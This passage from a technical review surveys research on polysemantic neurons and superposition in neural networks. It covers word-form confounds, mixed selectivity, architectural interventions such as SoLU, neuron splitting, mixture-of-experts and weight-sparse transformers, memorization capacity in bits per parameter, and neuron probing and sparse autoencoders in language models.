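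Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for individual neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these form detectors responded about equally to both meanings of their word, and 0.1% clearly distinguished them. Among pairs of inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57% of those that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form.

These results do not mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are false alarms. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 changed category, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call these figures a conservative lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest form detectors for each word. The search also favours neurons that respond steadily to every use of a word, so it is less likely to find neurons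 that distinguish meanings.

Part of the overlap is unavoidable in models like GPT-2, which read from left to right and so cannot use the words after "bank" to work out its meaning at that point. BERT reads in both directions, and the effect of word form fell further in its later layers, to a minimum of 21% of the range. A neuron that detects a word regardless of its meaning is arguably monosemantic, but the same neuron may also respond to unrelated words, and word form does not explain those responses.

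### Mixed selectivity in the brain

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Neuroscientists also explain its usefulness differently. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues argued that neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex combine several aspects of a task because this raises the dimension of the brain's activity, which lets later neurons read out more functions of that activity.

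If one neuron represents x and another represents y, and each is either on or off, their four combinations form the corners of a square. No straight line separates the two corners where the XOR of x and y is 1 from the two where it is 0. Adding a third neuron that responds only when both are on lifts one corner out of the plane, and a weighted sum of the three neurons then gives the XOR. The third neuron must combine x and y nonlinearly, because one that computed x + y would leave the four points in a plane.

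This kind of mixing uses more neurons than there are inputs, so it does not save space. It may explain some neurons that look polysemantic in artificial networks. Whether they are polysemantic depends on whether "both inputs are on" counts as a separate feature.

### Telling the causes apart

None of this contradicts the capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues, who wrote that polysemanticity has other causes, such as rotated features, which they did not study. Their rule for dividing capacity describes when sharing gives the lowest loss, so it is compatible with mixed neurons that arise in other ways and with training that does not find the best division. The capacity theory also predicts two effects that chance collisions do not explain: mixing increases with sparsity in networks with a fixed shortage of neurons, and less important features share first.

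The possible causes lead to different expectations about what happens when researchers change a network:

| Cause | Effect of adding neurons | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of neurons | Sharing stops lowering the loss once D reaches N | At the original width, sharing gives a lower loss than any code without overlaps |
| Chance collisions | The number of mixed neurons falls as 1/D | Separating the features hardly changes the loss |
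| Rotated features | No reliable effect | One rotation gives each feature its own axis |
| Redundancy | Mixing can continue | Features survive the removal of single neurons, and mixing grows with dropout |
| Word form | No reliable effect | Responses follow a word across its meanings but not to its synonyms |

Comparing losses is probably the most direct test for a shortage. Shi and colleagues define a "superposition benefit", which compares how well a code reconstructs the features with how well the best code of the same width without overlaps does. A chance collision in a layer with room to spare has no such benefit. Calculating the benefit requires knowing the features, so it is much easier to apply to toy models than to language models.

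Lecomte and colleagues suggest a treatment for mixed neurons that could also serve as a test. It duplicates a mixed neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and continues training. Each copy might then come to represent one of the two features. In their own autoencoder, this would probably work only about half the time, because each feature settles on the copy where the noise made its weight larger, and both may settle on the same copy. Duplication also adds a neuron, so it could separate features that shared one because the network had too few. A large drop in loss would suggest that this had happened.

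Retraining from new starting weights is less conclusive. Chance collisions should mix different features each time, but a shortage can too if the features are interchangeable. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that language models with different architectures and training share much of their polysemantic structure, and conclude that this structure is not random. Random starting weights alone can't easily explain the similarity. It is compatible with a shortage, but also with correlated features or shared word forms, since the models learn from similar text.

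## Experiments that change the network's architecture

If features share neurons because a network lacks capacity, giving it more capacity should separate them. Researchers have tried this by adding neurons, removing connections and running only part of the network on each input. Others have kept the size fixed and changed the activation function or the starting weights. Several of these changes alter more than one property of the network, so interpreting the results requires knowing what the researchers held fixed.

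### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, left the number of neurons alone and replaced the GeLU activation in transformers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax divides the exponential of each neuron's input by the sum of the exponentials for the whole layer, so large inputs suppress small ones. Each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its softmax value. If four neurons receive the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), their outputs are about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If a feature of the same total strength is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each output is only 0.5. The function therefore produces a larger output when a feature is represented by a single neuron.

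In randomized, blinded tests, a larger fraction of neurons seemed to match a concept people could easily understand, with little or no drop in performance. But the team, at the AI company Anthropic, also found some evidence that the function made some features easier to read by hiding others. They suspected that many features the network needed to reach its low loss still did not line up with neurons. The post *Interpretability isn't Free* takes this as a hint that part of the problem may be impossible to solve.

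Small activations can still carry features if later layers scale them up. Counting the neurons that respond to only one feature leaves out features that have no such neuron, so the count can rise even if the number of overlapping features doesn't fall.

### Different solutions with the same loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that networks of the same size can reach the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Their data had 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear map had to recover all 512. In the main comparison, the layer had 1,024 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own, although the input had too few dimensions for each feature to have its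 own dimension.

To measure how much each neuron mixed features, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

Networks trained with a higher learning rate, and so with larger steps, ended with more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features, so chance collisions between pairs of features cannot explain the mixing. Jermyn and colleagues do not understand how the most mixed networks work.

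The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference. The researchers therefore started every bias near −1, low enough to silence all the neurons. A silent ReLU neuron cannot learn, so they applied a small weight decay that slowly raised the biases until the neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. With this setup, the network became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and its loss was slightly lower.

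When the task also required absolute values, the negative biases worked only with a high learning rate or less weight decay. Even the cleanest networks kept about 64 heavily mixed neurons, as many as the input had dimensions. Together, these neurons computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

In this task, the networks could reach a low loss without most of the mixing. Adding neurons also made them more monosemantic, and with modestly more neurons than features, every feature could have at least one neuron of its own. But wider layers need more computation, and when Jermyn and colleagues removed weights to reduce it, the loss rose substantially.

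### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success with wide, sparse layers. They trained an ordinary network for 25 passes through the data, then replaced each neuron with two or four copies and divided its incoming weights among them, so that no two of these copies shared an input. The copies needed extra outgoing weights, so the researchers removed the smallest weights in the network to restore the original number. They then trained both the split network and the original for another 25 passes.

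One task used logical formulas whose inputs formed groups of four. The output had to be 1 if all four inputs in at least one group were on. In a longer training run with eight groups and eight original neurons, accuracy was 78.7% without splitting. Splitting each neuron into two raised it to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

To measure mixing, Kong and colleagues treated each group as a feature and added up the feature capacities as Scherlis and colleagues define them. All the networks in this table started with eight neurons:

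| Groups | Total capacity, original | Split by group | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

With 32 groups, the original network used nearly all of its capacity of 8 and needed more neurons to improve much further. With eight groups, it used only half of its capacity. Eight neurons were enough to keep eight groups apart, but training had not found such an arrangement, so splitting may have helped mainly by leading training to a better one.

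These measures partly reflect the intervention itself. For example, the average cosine similarity between neurons fell from 0.29 to 0.15 or 0.17 with eight groups, but copies of one neuron that share no inputs have zero similarity by construction. The intervention does not guarantee higher accuracy, so the accuracy gain is better evidence that mixing had been harmful.

Kong and colleagues explain the success of random splits by estimating how often one neuron receives all the inputs of two groups. When each neuron has half the inputs, the probability is about 1/256 per neuron. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of these collisions falls to about 1/128 of its original value. However, a neuron needs all four inputs of a group to compute that group's AND by itself. With eight original neurons and eight groups, a random split leaves about 40% of the groups without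 such a neuron. The estimate does not cover these groups, which the network must detect by combining several neurons.

The researchers also tested splitting on image classification, where they did not know the true features. Random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated groups of features. Splitting helped more when the network had more to represent. With ten original neurons, a random split raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on 40 classes of images and by 5.9 points on 100 classes.

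Less interference may not explain all of these gains. In one test with an image network trained from scratch, the version with eight neurons failed to train, staying at 1% accuracy (chance level for 100 classes), while splitting by estimated groups raised accuracy to 42%. Splitting therefore probably made training easier as well.

*DUNE* (2026) replaces a trained neuron with one subunit per concept while keeping the network's behaviour unchanged. This may make the network easier to interpret, but it cannot test whether mixing concepts in one neuron was hurting performance.

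### Running only part of the network

An ordinary network evaluates every neuron on every input, so sharing a neuron among five rare features saves computation. If a network could evaluate only the neurons it needed, five separate neurons, each needed on 1% of inputs, would take about as much computation as one shared neuron needed on 5%. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that such a network should split its shared neurons into separate ones, one for each feature.

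Mixture-of-experts models, which include several leading language models, come closer to this than ordinary models do. They divide a layer into parts called experts, and a small router chooses which experts run on each input. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied toy versions in which each expert is a small ReLU autoencoder.

They first compared networks with the same total size, each compressing 100 equally important features:

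| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts run per input | Dimensions run per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network represented the most features per dimension. With more experts, the number fell towards one feature per dimension. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

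This comparison is a weak test of the 2022 argument that a network will use extra neurons to separate features if idle neurons require no computation. It kept the total number of dimensions fixed, so the mixture-of-experts networks had no extra ones to use. With about one feature per dimension, they represented only about 20 of the 100 features. They had less superposition partly because they dropped features that the dense network kept.

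The share of experts that ran on each input also stayed between 20% and 25%, so the trend among these three networks does not show the effect of running a smaller share. The trend may come partly from the measure, which divides by the number of experts run per input. Dividing by that number is correct if the measure weights each expert by its probability of being used, because those probabilities add up to the number of experts run. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe the weights as average router weights, which add up to 1. With those weights, the measure would fall as the number of experts run rose from one to five, even if the features stayed the same.

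A second experiment is closer to the prediction. The researchers increased the number of experts from one to the number of features, but ran one expert of fixed size on each input, so the total number of dimensions grew while the computation per input stayed about the same. The average loss fell, the experts had less superposition, and one expert often specialized in the most important feature.

These results agree with the prediction, but the networks had only two or three features. Dense networks also mix features less when they have more dimensions, and the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of routing from the effect of the added dimensions.

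The sharp phase changes seen in dense toy models disappeared when there were several experts. Features gradually became less mixed, and when p was between about 0.3 and 0.5, similar settings often led to quite different arrangements. Chaudhari and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting and kept the best, but training was less stable with more experts, which could blur a boundary that the best possible networks would show.

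Larger toy networks still had a lot of superposition. In 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten ten-dimensional experts, an expert represented an average of only 0.7 features without substantial interference. The average rose to 1.0 when the router started with a separate set of features assigned to each expert. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a network that avoids superposition by having one expert for every combination of active features. With 100 features and up to five active at once, it would need about 75 million experts.

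In all these experiments, "more monosemantic" means less overlap between feature directions, not neurons that respond to fewer features. A real router chooses whole experts, and a chosen expert runs all its neurons even when only one of its features is active. The experiments therefore support the prediction about superposition in a few very small cases, but they don't test it in a language model.

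### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at the AI company OpenAI limited the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many places. The models also kept only the largest quarter of activations at each point.

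The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit held at its average activation. Those units and the connections between them form a circuit. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data.

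The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, carries the result to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuits from the model, performance on the tasks fell severely.

Circuit size measures mixing only indirectly, because a unit in a small circuit may do something else on other inputs. The researchers checked units from the quotation-mark circuit on the full training data and found that some, but not all, were exactly monosemantic. They also found that sparser weights raised the kurtosis of activations in the residual stream, the vector that layers read from and add to. A sum of many independent features has a kurtosis close to 3, so higher values are consistent with fewer features per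 coordinate.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether "on" and "off" were enough to describe each unit by replacing its activation with one of two values. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, this tended to work less well in models with sparser weights. So even when a circuit is smaller, the exact strengths of its units' activations can matter more.

For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Wider models had smaller circuits at the same loss. When the model grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed, the loss fell and the circuits shrank.

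The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in a sparse model, or that their models, with widths in the thousands, are still too narrow. Making the models wide enough should remove the remaining mixing only if the second explanation is correct.

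A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Width, sparsity and the choice of solution

Kong and colleagues tested whether their gains came from having more neurons or from giving the copies separate inputs. In a control network, each copy received a random set of inputs that could overlap with those of other copies. The number of neurons and the number of nonzero weights matched those of the split network. The table gives the accuracy on 100 classes of images, with features supplied by the image model CLIP:

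| Original neurons | Original | Copies may share inputs | Copies share no inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that separating the inputs matters more than adding neurons. This fits the results for 32 or more neurons, but there the gains are less than one percentage point. In the narrowest networks, where splitting helps most, the control achieves all or nearly all of the gain, even though with two copies per neuron it starts without about a quarter of the trained incoming weights. A proper split keeps nearly all of them. Having more, sparser neurons therefore seems to explain most of the large gains.

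The control still does not separate width from sparsity, because every copy has fewer inputs than the original neuron. The experiments by Gao and colleagues come closer to separating them. Removing weights at a fixed width made circuits smaller, so sparsity can help without extra width, but it reduced performance. Adding width at a fixed number of nonzero weights improved performance but also left each neuron with fewer connections. Extra width therefore seems to offset the performance lost to sparse connections, and neither change alone explains the whole improvement.

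Training matters even when the final architecture is the same. Kong and colleagues got higher final accuracy by splitting neurons earlier, with the same total amount of training. Letting the network change which weights were nonzero after the split improved accuracy further, without adding neurons or weights. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which had more neurons than features, the solution that training reached could by itself determine whether most neurons were mixed.

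Fixing the number of nonzero weights also does not fix a network's total information, because the positions of those weights carry information. Splitting each neuron into two adds one bit per incoming weight to record which copy the weight belongs to, and splitting it into four adds two bits. When only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, in addition to the bits for its value.

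## Capacity measured in bits

Researchers asked how much a network can memorize long before anyone asked how many features share a layer. They usually trained the network on random data, because a network can only learn such data by storing it, and measured its capacity in bits per weight or per neuron. This capacity is an upper limit on the information a network can hold, but the same number of bits can describe very different numbers of features.

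### Random patterns in a single neuron

The simplest case is a threshold unit, a neuron that outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its D inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. It has to learn a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, for each of P input patterns. Cover (1965) counted how many of the 2^P possible labelings the unit can produce with some choice of weights. If every set of D or fewer patterns is linearly independent, the fraction it can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than D heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses.

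With two inputs and four patterns, for example, the weights define a line through the origin that separates the two labels. Turning the line through a full circle changes one label at a time, and each pattern changes label twice, so the unit can produce 8 of the 16 labelings, or 1/2. This is also the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three coin tosses.

The fraction is 1/2 whenever P = 2D, because 2D − 1 tosses of a fair coin are as likely to give fewer than D heads as D or more. When D is large, the fraction drops sharply around this point. For 1,000 weights, the approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives about 99% of labelings for 1,900 patterns and 1.5% for 2,100. A threshold unit can therefore memorize about two random patterns per weight. Each label is one bit, so the capacity is about two bits per weight, even if the weights are real numbers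 of unlimited precision.

Elizabeth Gardner derived the same limit in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. She calculated the typical fraction of weight vectors of a fixed length that label every pattern correctly. This fraction shrinks to zero as P approaches 2D. Marc Mézard explained in *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) that the method also gives the typical number of networks that make a given number of errors. Gardner's formula also covers safety margins. If the weighted sum must clear the threshold by at least its typical size, the capacity falls from two patterns per weight to about 0.5.

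A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between D neurons, each set to +1 or −1. The weight between two neurons is positive if they agree in most of the stored patterns and negative if they usually disagree. The network recalls a pattern from a damaged copy by repeatedly setting each neuron to the sign of its weighted input. The other stored patterns interfere with recall, much as overlapping features interfere with each other. With P stored patterns, this interference is typically √(P/D) times the size of the signal. The network can store about 0.138 random patterns per neuron, and at this limit fewer than 2% of the neurons in a recalled pattern are wrong. With more patterns, errors cause further errors and recall fails.

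Each pattern has D bits and the network has about D²/2 separate weights, so this limit is about 0.28 bits per weight. Each neuron is a threshold unit with about D inputs. By Cover's count, better weights could therefore keep about 2D patterns stable, or 14 times as many. But those patterns would have no safety margin, and the network could not reliably repair damaged copies.

Cover also related capacity to generalization. A threshold unit's prediction for a new pattern is likely to be ambiguous unless the unit has been trained on more patterns than its capacity, because the many weight settings that fit a smaller set are likely to disagree.

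### Information in the activations

The limits above apply to a network's weights. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) studied activations and calculated how much information a sum of random vectors can carry. In their main example, a network stores a sequence made from 27 symbols (the letters and the space), each with its own random vector. The network reorders the vector's coordinates to mark the symbol's position, then adds the result to the sum. To read a position, it reverses the reordering, projects the sum onto all 27 vectors and picks the symbol with the largest result.

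When a layer of D neurons holds M symbols, the signal is √(D/M) times the typical interference. The capacity formulas imply that 1,000 neurons can hold about 44 symbols if the network has to read each with 99% accuracy, or about 0.2 bits per neuron. Adding more symbols causes more errors but at first increases the total information. The total peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, with about 170 symbols, although the network misreads roughly a third of them. If the symbols come from a much larger set, the peak exceeds 0.5 bits per neuron.

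Vectors trained by gradient descent did no better than random ones, and setting many of their entries to zero made no difference. As in the earlier precision example, the readout limits this code far more than precision does.

### Bits per parameter in language models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Each person's details contain about 47.6 bits. For a set of one million people, recording which of 160 million possible names are in use adds about 7 bits per person, bringing the total to about 55 million bits.

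Researchers trained models with between one million and half a billion parameters, then used the models' losses on names and details, ignoring the rest of each sentence, to calculate how much information they stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about a million people takes about 27 million parameters.

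Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 hardly changed the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Removing all the MLP layers, which contain a transformer's neurons, had little effect on capacity per parameter after 1,000 exposures. The attention layers can evidently store facts too, so bits per parameter doesn't measure how much the neurons hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random text in *How much do language models memorize?* Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They defined memorization as the number of bits that a trained model saves when compressing the data. As the dataset grew, total memorization rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

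The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 for those trained in 32-bit, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%. A fit to the 16-bit results gave the headline figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. These figures are lower bounds on what the architecture can store, because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

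The two estimates differ partly because they count different information. Morris and colleagues counted every token, which covered everything their models could learn from the data. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only people's names and biographical details, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. They measured a slightly lower capacity when each person had one fixed biography instead of many rewordings, and they attribute the difference to the model memorizing sentence structure.

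The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues trained their models long enough to show each of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times. With 8 million sequences, each appeared only about 256 times, and the model memorized little more than half as much as with smaller datasets. Neither team tried the other's data, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A width of 19 was enough for the largest set, about 700,000 bits, and the layer itself had only 4,617 parameters. This result seems at first to overturn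 both estimates.

However, every subject, relation and object had its own vector in an embedding table, which held 99% of that network's parameters. With the table included, the networks with 1,560 or more facts stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. In another test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192, which raised the required width from 6 to 45. Their figures imply about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one, so the narrower network had stored more of its information in the table.

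The required width also depended on training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75, instead of logarithmically. They suggest that limited tuning and short training explain why earlier studies found less favourable scaling.

Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts, up to logarithmic factors. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter only if the fixed number assumes limited precision and the proof does not. A million random yes-or-no facts contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters would need at least 1,000 bits each to hold them.

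Another recent measurement is much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers trained on random labels. A straight line fitted to six network sizes gave 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if the line had to pass through zero. The smallest network stored only about 4,900 bits, so the result may not apply to larger models, but it suggests that the task, the network or the training can change the number of bits per parameter several-fold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical link between a model's size and its factual capacity, but this range covers only the two earlier estimates.

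### Stored examples and stored features

Henighan and colleagues connected memorization to features by training the ReLU autoencoder on a fixed set of T examples. Each example had 10,000 features, about ten of them active, and the network compressed it into two dimensions. The researchers scaled every example to length 1, which makes memorization easier.

With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners, one for each example. The network had stored the examples in superposition instead of the features. Henighan and colleagues applied the formula for feature capacity to the examples' hidden vectors in place of feature directions, and found that each example had a 2/T share of the two dimensions. Examples suit superposition because each input is a single example, so two stored examples are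 never active together.

In principle, a polygon can hold any number of examples, but neighbouring corners become harder to tell apart as more are added. If no two of the T examples share an active feature, a ReLU can remove all the interference from neighbouring examples only if the hidden vectors have a squared length of at least 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). This means a length of about 22 for 100 examples and 225 for 1,000. A network with limited weights or precision therefore cannot keep adding examples this way.

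With many examples, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With an intermediate number, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern. The test loss, which measures errors on new inputs, rose to a peak in this middle range and then fell again, which is called double descent. Double descent also occurred with more than two hidden dimensions.

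Adam Jermyn replicated the three stages, but his networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU.

Jermyn then tested what determines when networks switch from storing examples to learning general features. Changing the sparsity moved this transition, but changing the weight decay, which limits the lengths of the vectors, did not. Networks with very different values of p began to learn general features once each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions. A network could also store examples and features together. When one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four features instead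 of learning a fifth.

Morris and colleagues found a similar transition in language models trained on real text. The models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew further, they memorized less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. Test loss worsened as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the information exceeded that capacity. One explanation they suggest is that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to share information between passages.

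This resembles Cover's result for a single neuron, in which generalization also becomes reliable only beyond capacity. Jermyn's experiments suggest that exceeding capacity may not be enough, because each feature must also appear often enough for the network to distinguish it from the others.

### Converting bits into features

A layer's capacity in bits can be turned into a number of features only with further assumptions. The earlier estimate for recording which s of N on-off features are active, on the order of s · log(N/s) bits, comes from counting the possible sets. There are about N^s/s! of them when s is far below N, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is approximately

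s · log₂(N/s) + 1.44s.

When N is much larger than s, the first term makes up most of the total. For 20 of 100,000 features, the first term alone gives 246 bits, while the exact number is 271. Allen-Zhu and Li use the first term to count the information in their list of names.

The same 271 bits can describe very different numbers of features:

| Features active at once | Total number of features |
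|---|---|
| 10 | 650 million |
| 20 | 100,000 |
| 40 | 1,700 |

The number of features a layer can represent depends heavily on how often they occur. An independent feature that is active half the time carries one bit per input, while one that is active on 0.1% of inputs carries about 0.011 bits. A layer that can carry 100 bits has room for 100 of the common features or nearly 9,000 of the rare ones, if the network can encode and read them efficiently.

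The number of bits needed also depends on how precisely the layer records each feature. If it must record the strength of each active feature on a scale of 16 levels, it needs 4 more bits per active feature. The 20 active features in the example then take 351 bits instead of 271, although the total number of features is unchanged.

Bits stored in the weights are even harder to convert. Weights can store individual training examples, as in the autoencoder with few examples, but they must also specify how the network computes one feature from others, which requires its own minimum number of parameters. The number of bits per fact also varies. Basareh and colleagues found that, for sufficiently large sets of facts, the network could be narrower if some of the facts followed from others, for example because a relation was symmetric. A network that has learned the rule can store fewer facts separately.

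## What large trained networks show

Converting a capacity in bits into a number of features requires knowing how often the features occur, but nobody has a list of the features in a large trained network. Researchers therefore count substitutes: properties that people have labelled, directions that an auxiliary network finds, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model processes and generates. The more closely these substitutes match the model's features, the more the counts reveal about capacity.

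### Probing a few neurons at a time

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) collected text labelled for more than 100 properties, such as the language of a passage or the part of speech of a word. For each property, they trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons in a layer. Keeping k small shows which neurons matter for predicting the property, whereas an ordinary probe uses the whole layer. They studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

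One neuron could be enough to represent a property of a whole passage. One neuron responded almost only to French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French passages by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) and by 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000). The loss on other text barely changed.

These neurons look monosemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues stress that this is extremely difficult to prove. A French neuron also responded to French names in other languages. Rare second features like this may never appear in a random sample of text. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no missed titles and no false alarms. Yet less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The headings hardly affected the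 score because they are rare in a random sample of other tokens.

Compound words gave a different result. The researchers chose 21 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons could distinguish a pair from text that contained only one of its words. In a wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Looking at only the strongest activations would have hidden this variety. For one such neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

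Adding several mixed neurons together removed most of the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each could respond even more strongly to other phrases. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data, because a phrase that activates one of the three rarely activates the other two. This kind of code suits compound words because only one word pair can end on a given token, so the network never has to represent two at once. A layer of the Pythia model with one billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. Even a tiny fraction of these sets could represent more phrases than the layer has neurons.

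The same neurons could look mixed if the features were merely rotated away from the neuron axes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared single neurons with random linear combinations of all the neurons in a layer. The single neurons detected compound words better, which would be unexpected if the features pointed in arbitrary directions.

A probe that sums several neurons can also succeed when none of them responds to unrelated features. For instance, a network might have separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, and a probe for "athlete" would combine them. The researchers found neurons that seemed to do this, although most turned out to respond to a sport in general. Therefore, finding that a probe succeeds with several neurons but fails with one is not enough to show that features share neurons.

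Gurnee and colleagues also write that proving superposition requires identifying more features than neurons. They did not do this, and their 21 compound words are far fewer than the neurons in any layer they studied. They argue that text contains so many names, phrases and facts that the features must outnumber the neurons. GPT-3, for example, probably stores information about more people than its roughly 5 million neurons. This makes a shortage of neurons plausible, but the number of people is not a count of the features the model uses to represent them.

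The weights provide some indirect evidence of superposition. In a simple model of it, neurons that detect many phrases need large input weights and strongly negative biases. The researchers found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers, which suggests that early layers have more superposition than later ones.

### Why dictionary sizes are not feature counts

Sparse autoencoders learn their own dictionary of directions, called latents, without needing labelled properties. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so these totals do not measure how many features the models have. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live, meaning they activated at least once on a large sample of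 text.

Live latents do not correspond one to one with features either. A wider dictionary often splits a broad latent into several narrower ones, and different latents can respond to nearly the same inputs. Both effects raise the count without any change in the model. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations even when it splits one network feature into several latents. Neither company has published the width of its model, so even a correct feature count would not give the number of features per dimension.

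Latents can also combine meanings that people would separate. Ait Hou and Hwa tested published autoencoders for GPT-2 on words with two distinct meanings. In each layer, 18% to 32% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both meanings. The figures were nearly the same for dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents. For the model Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

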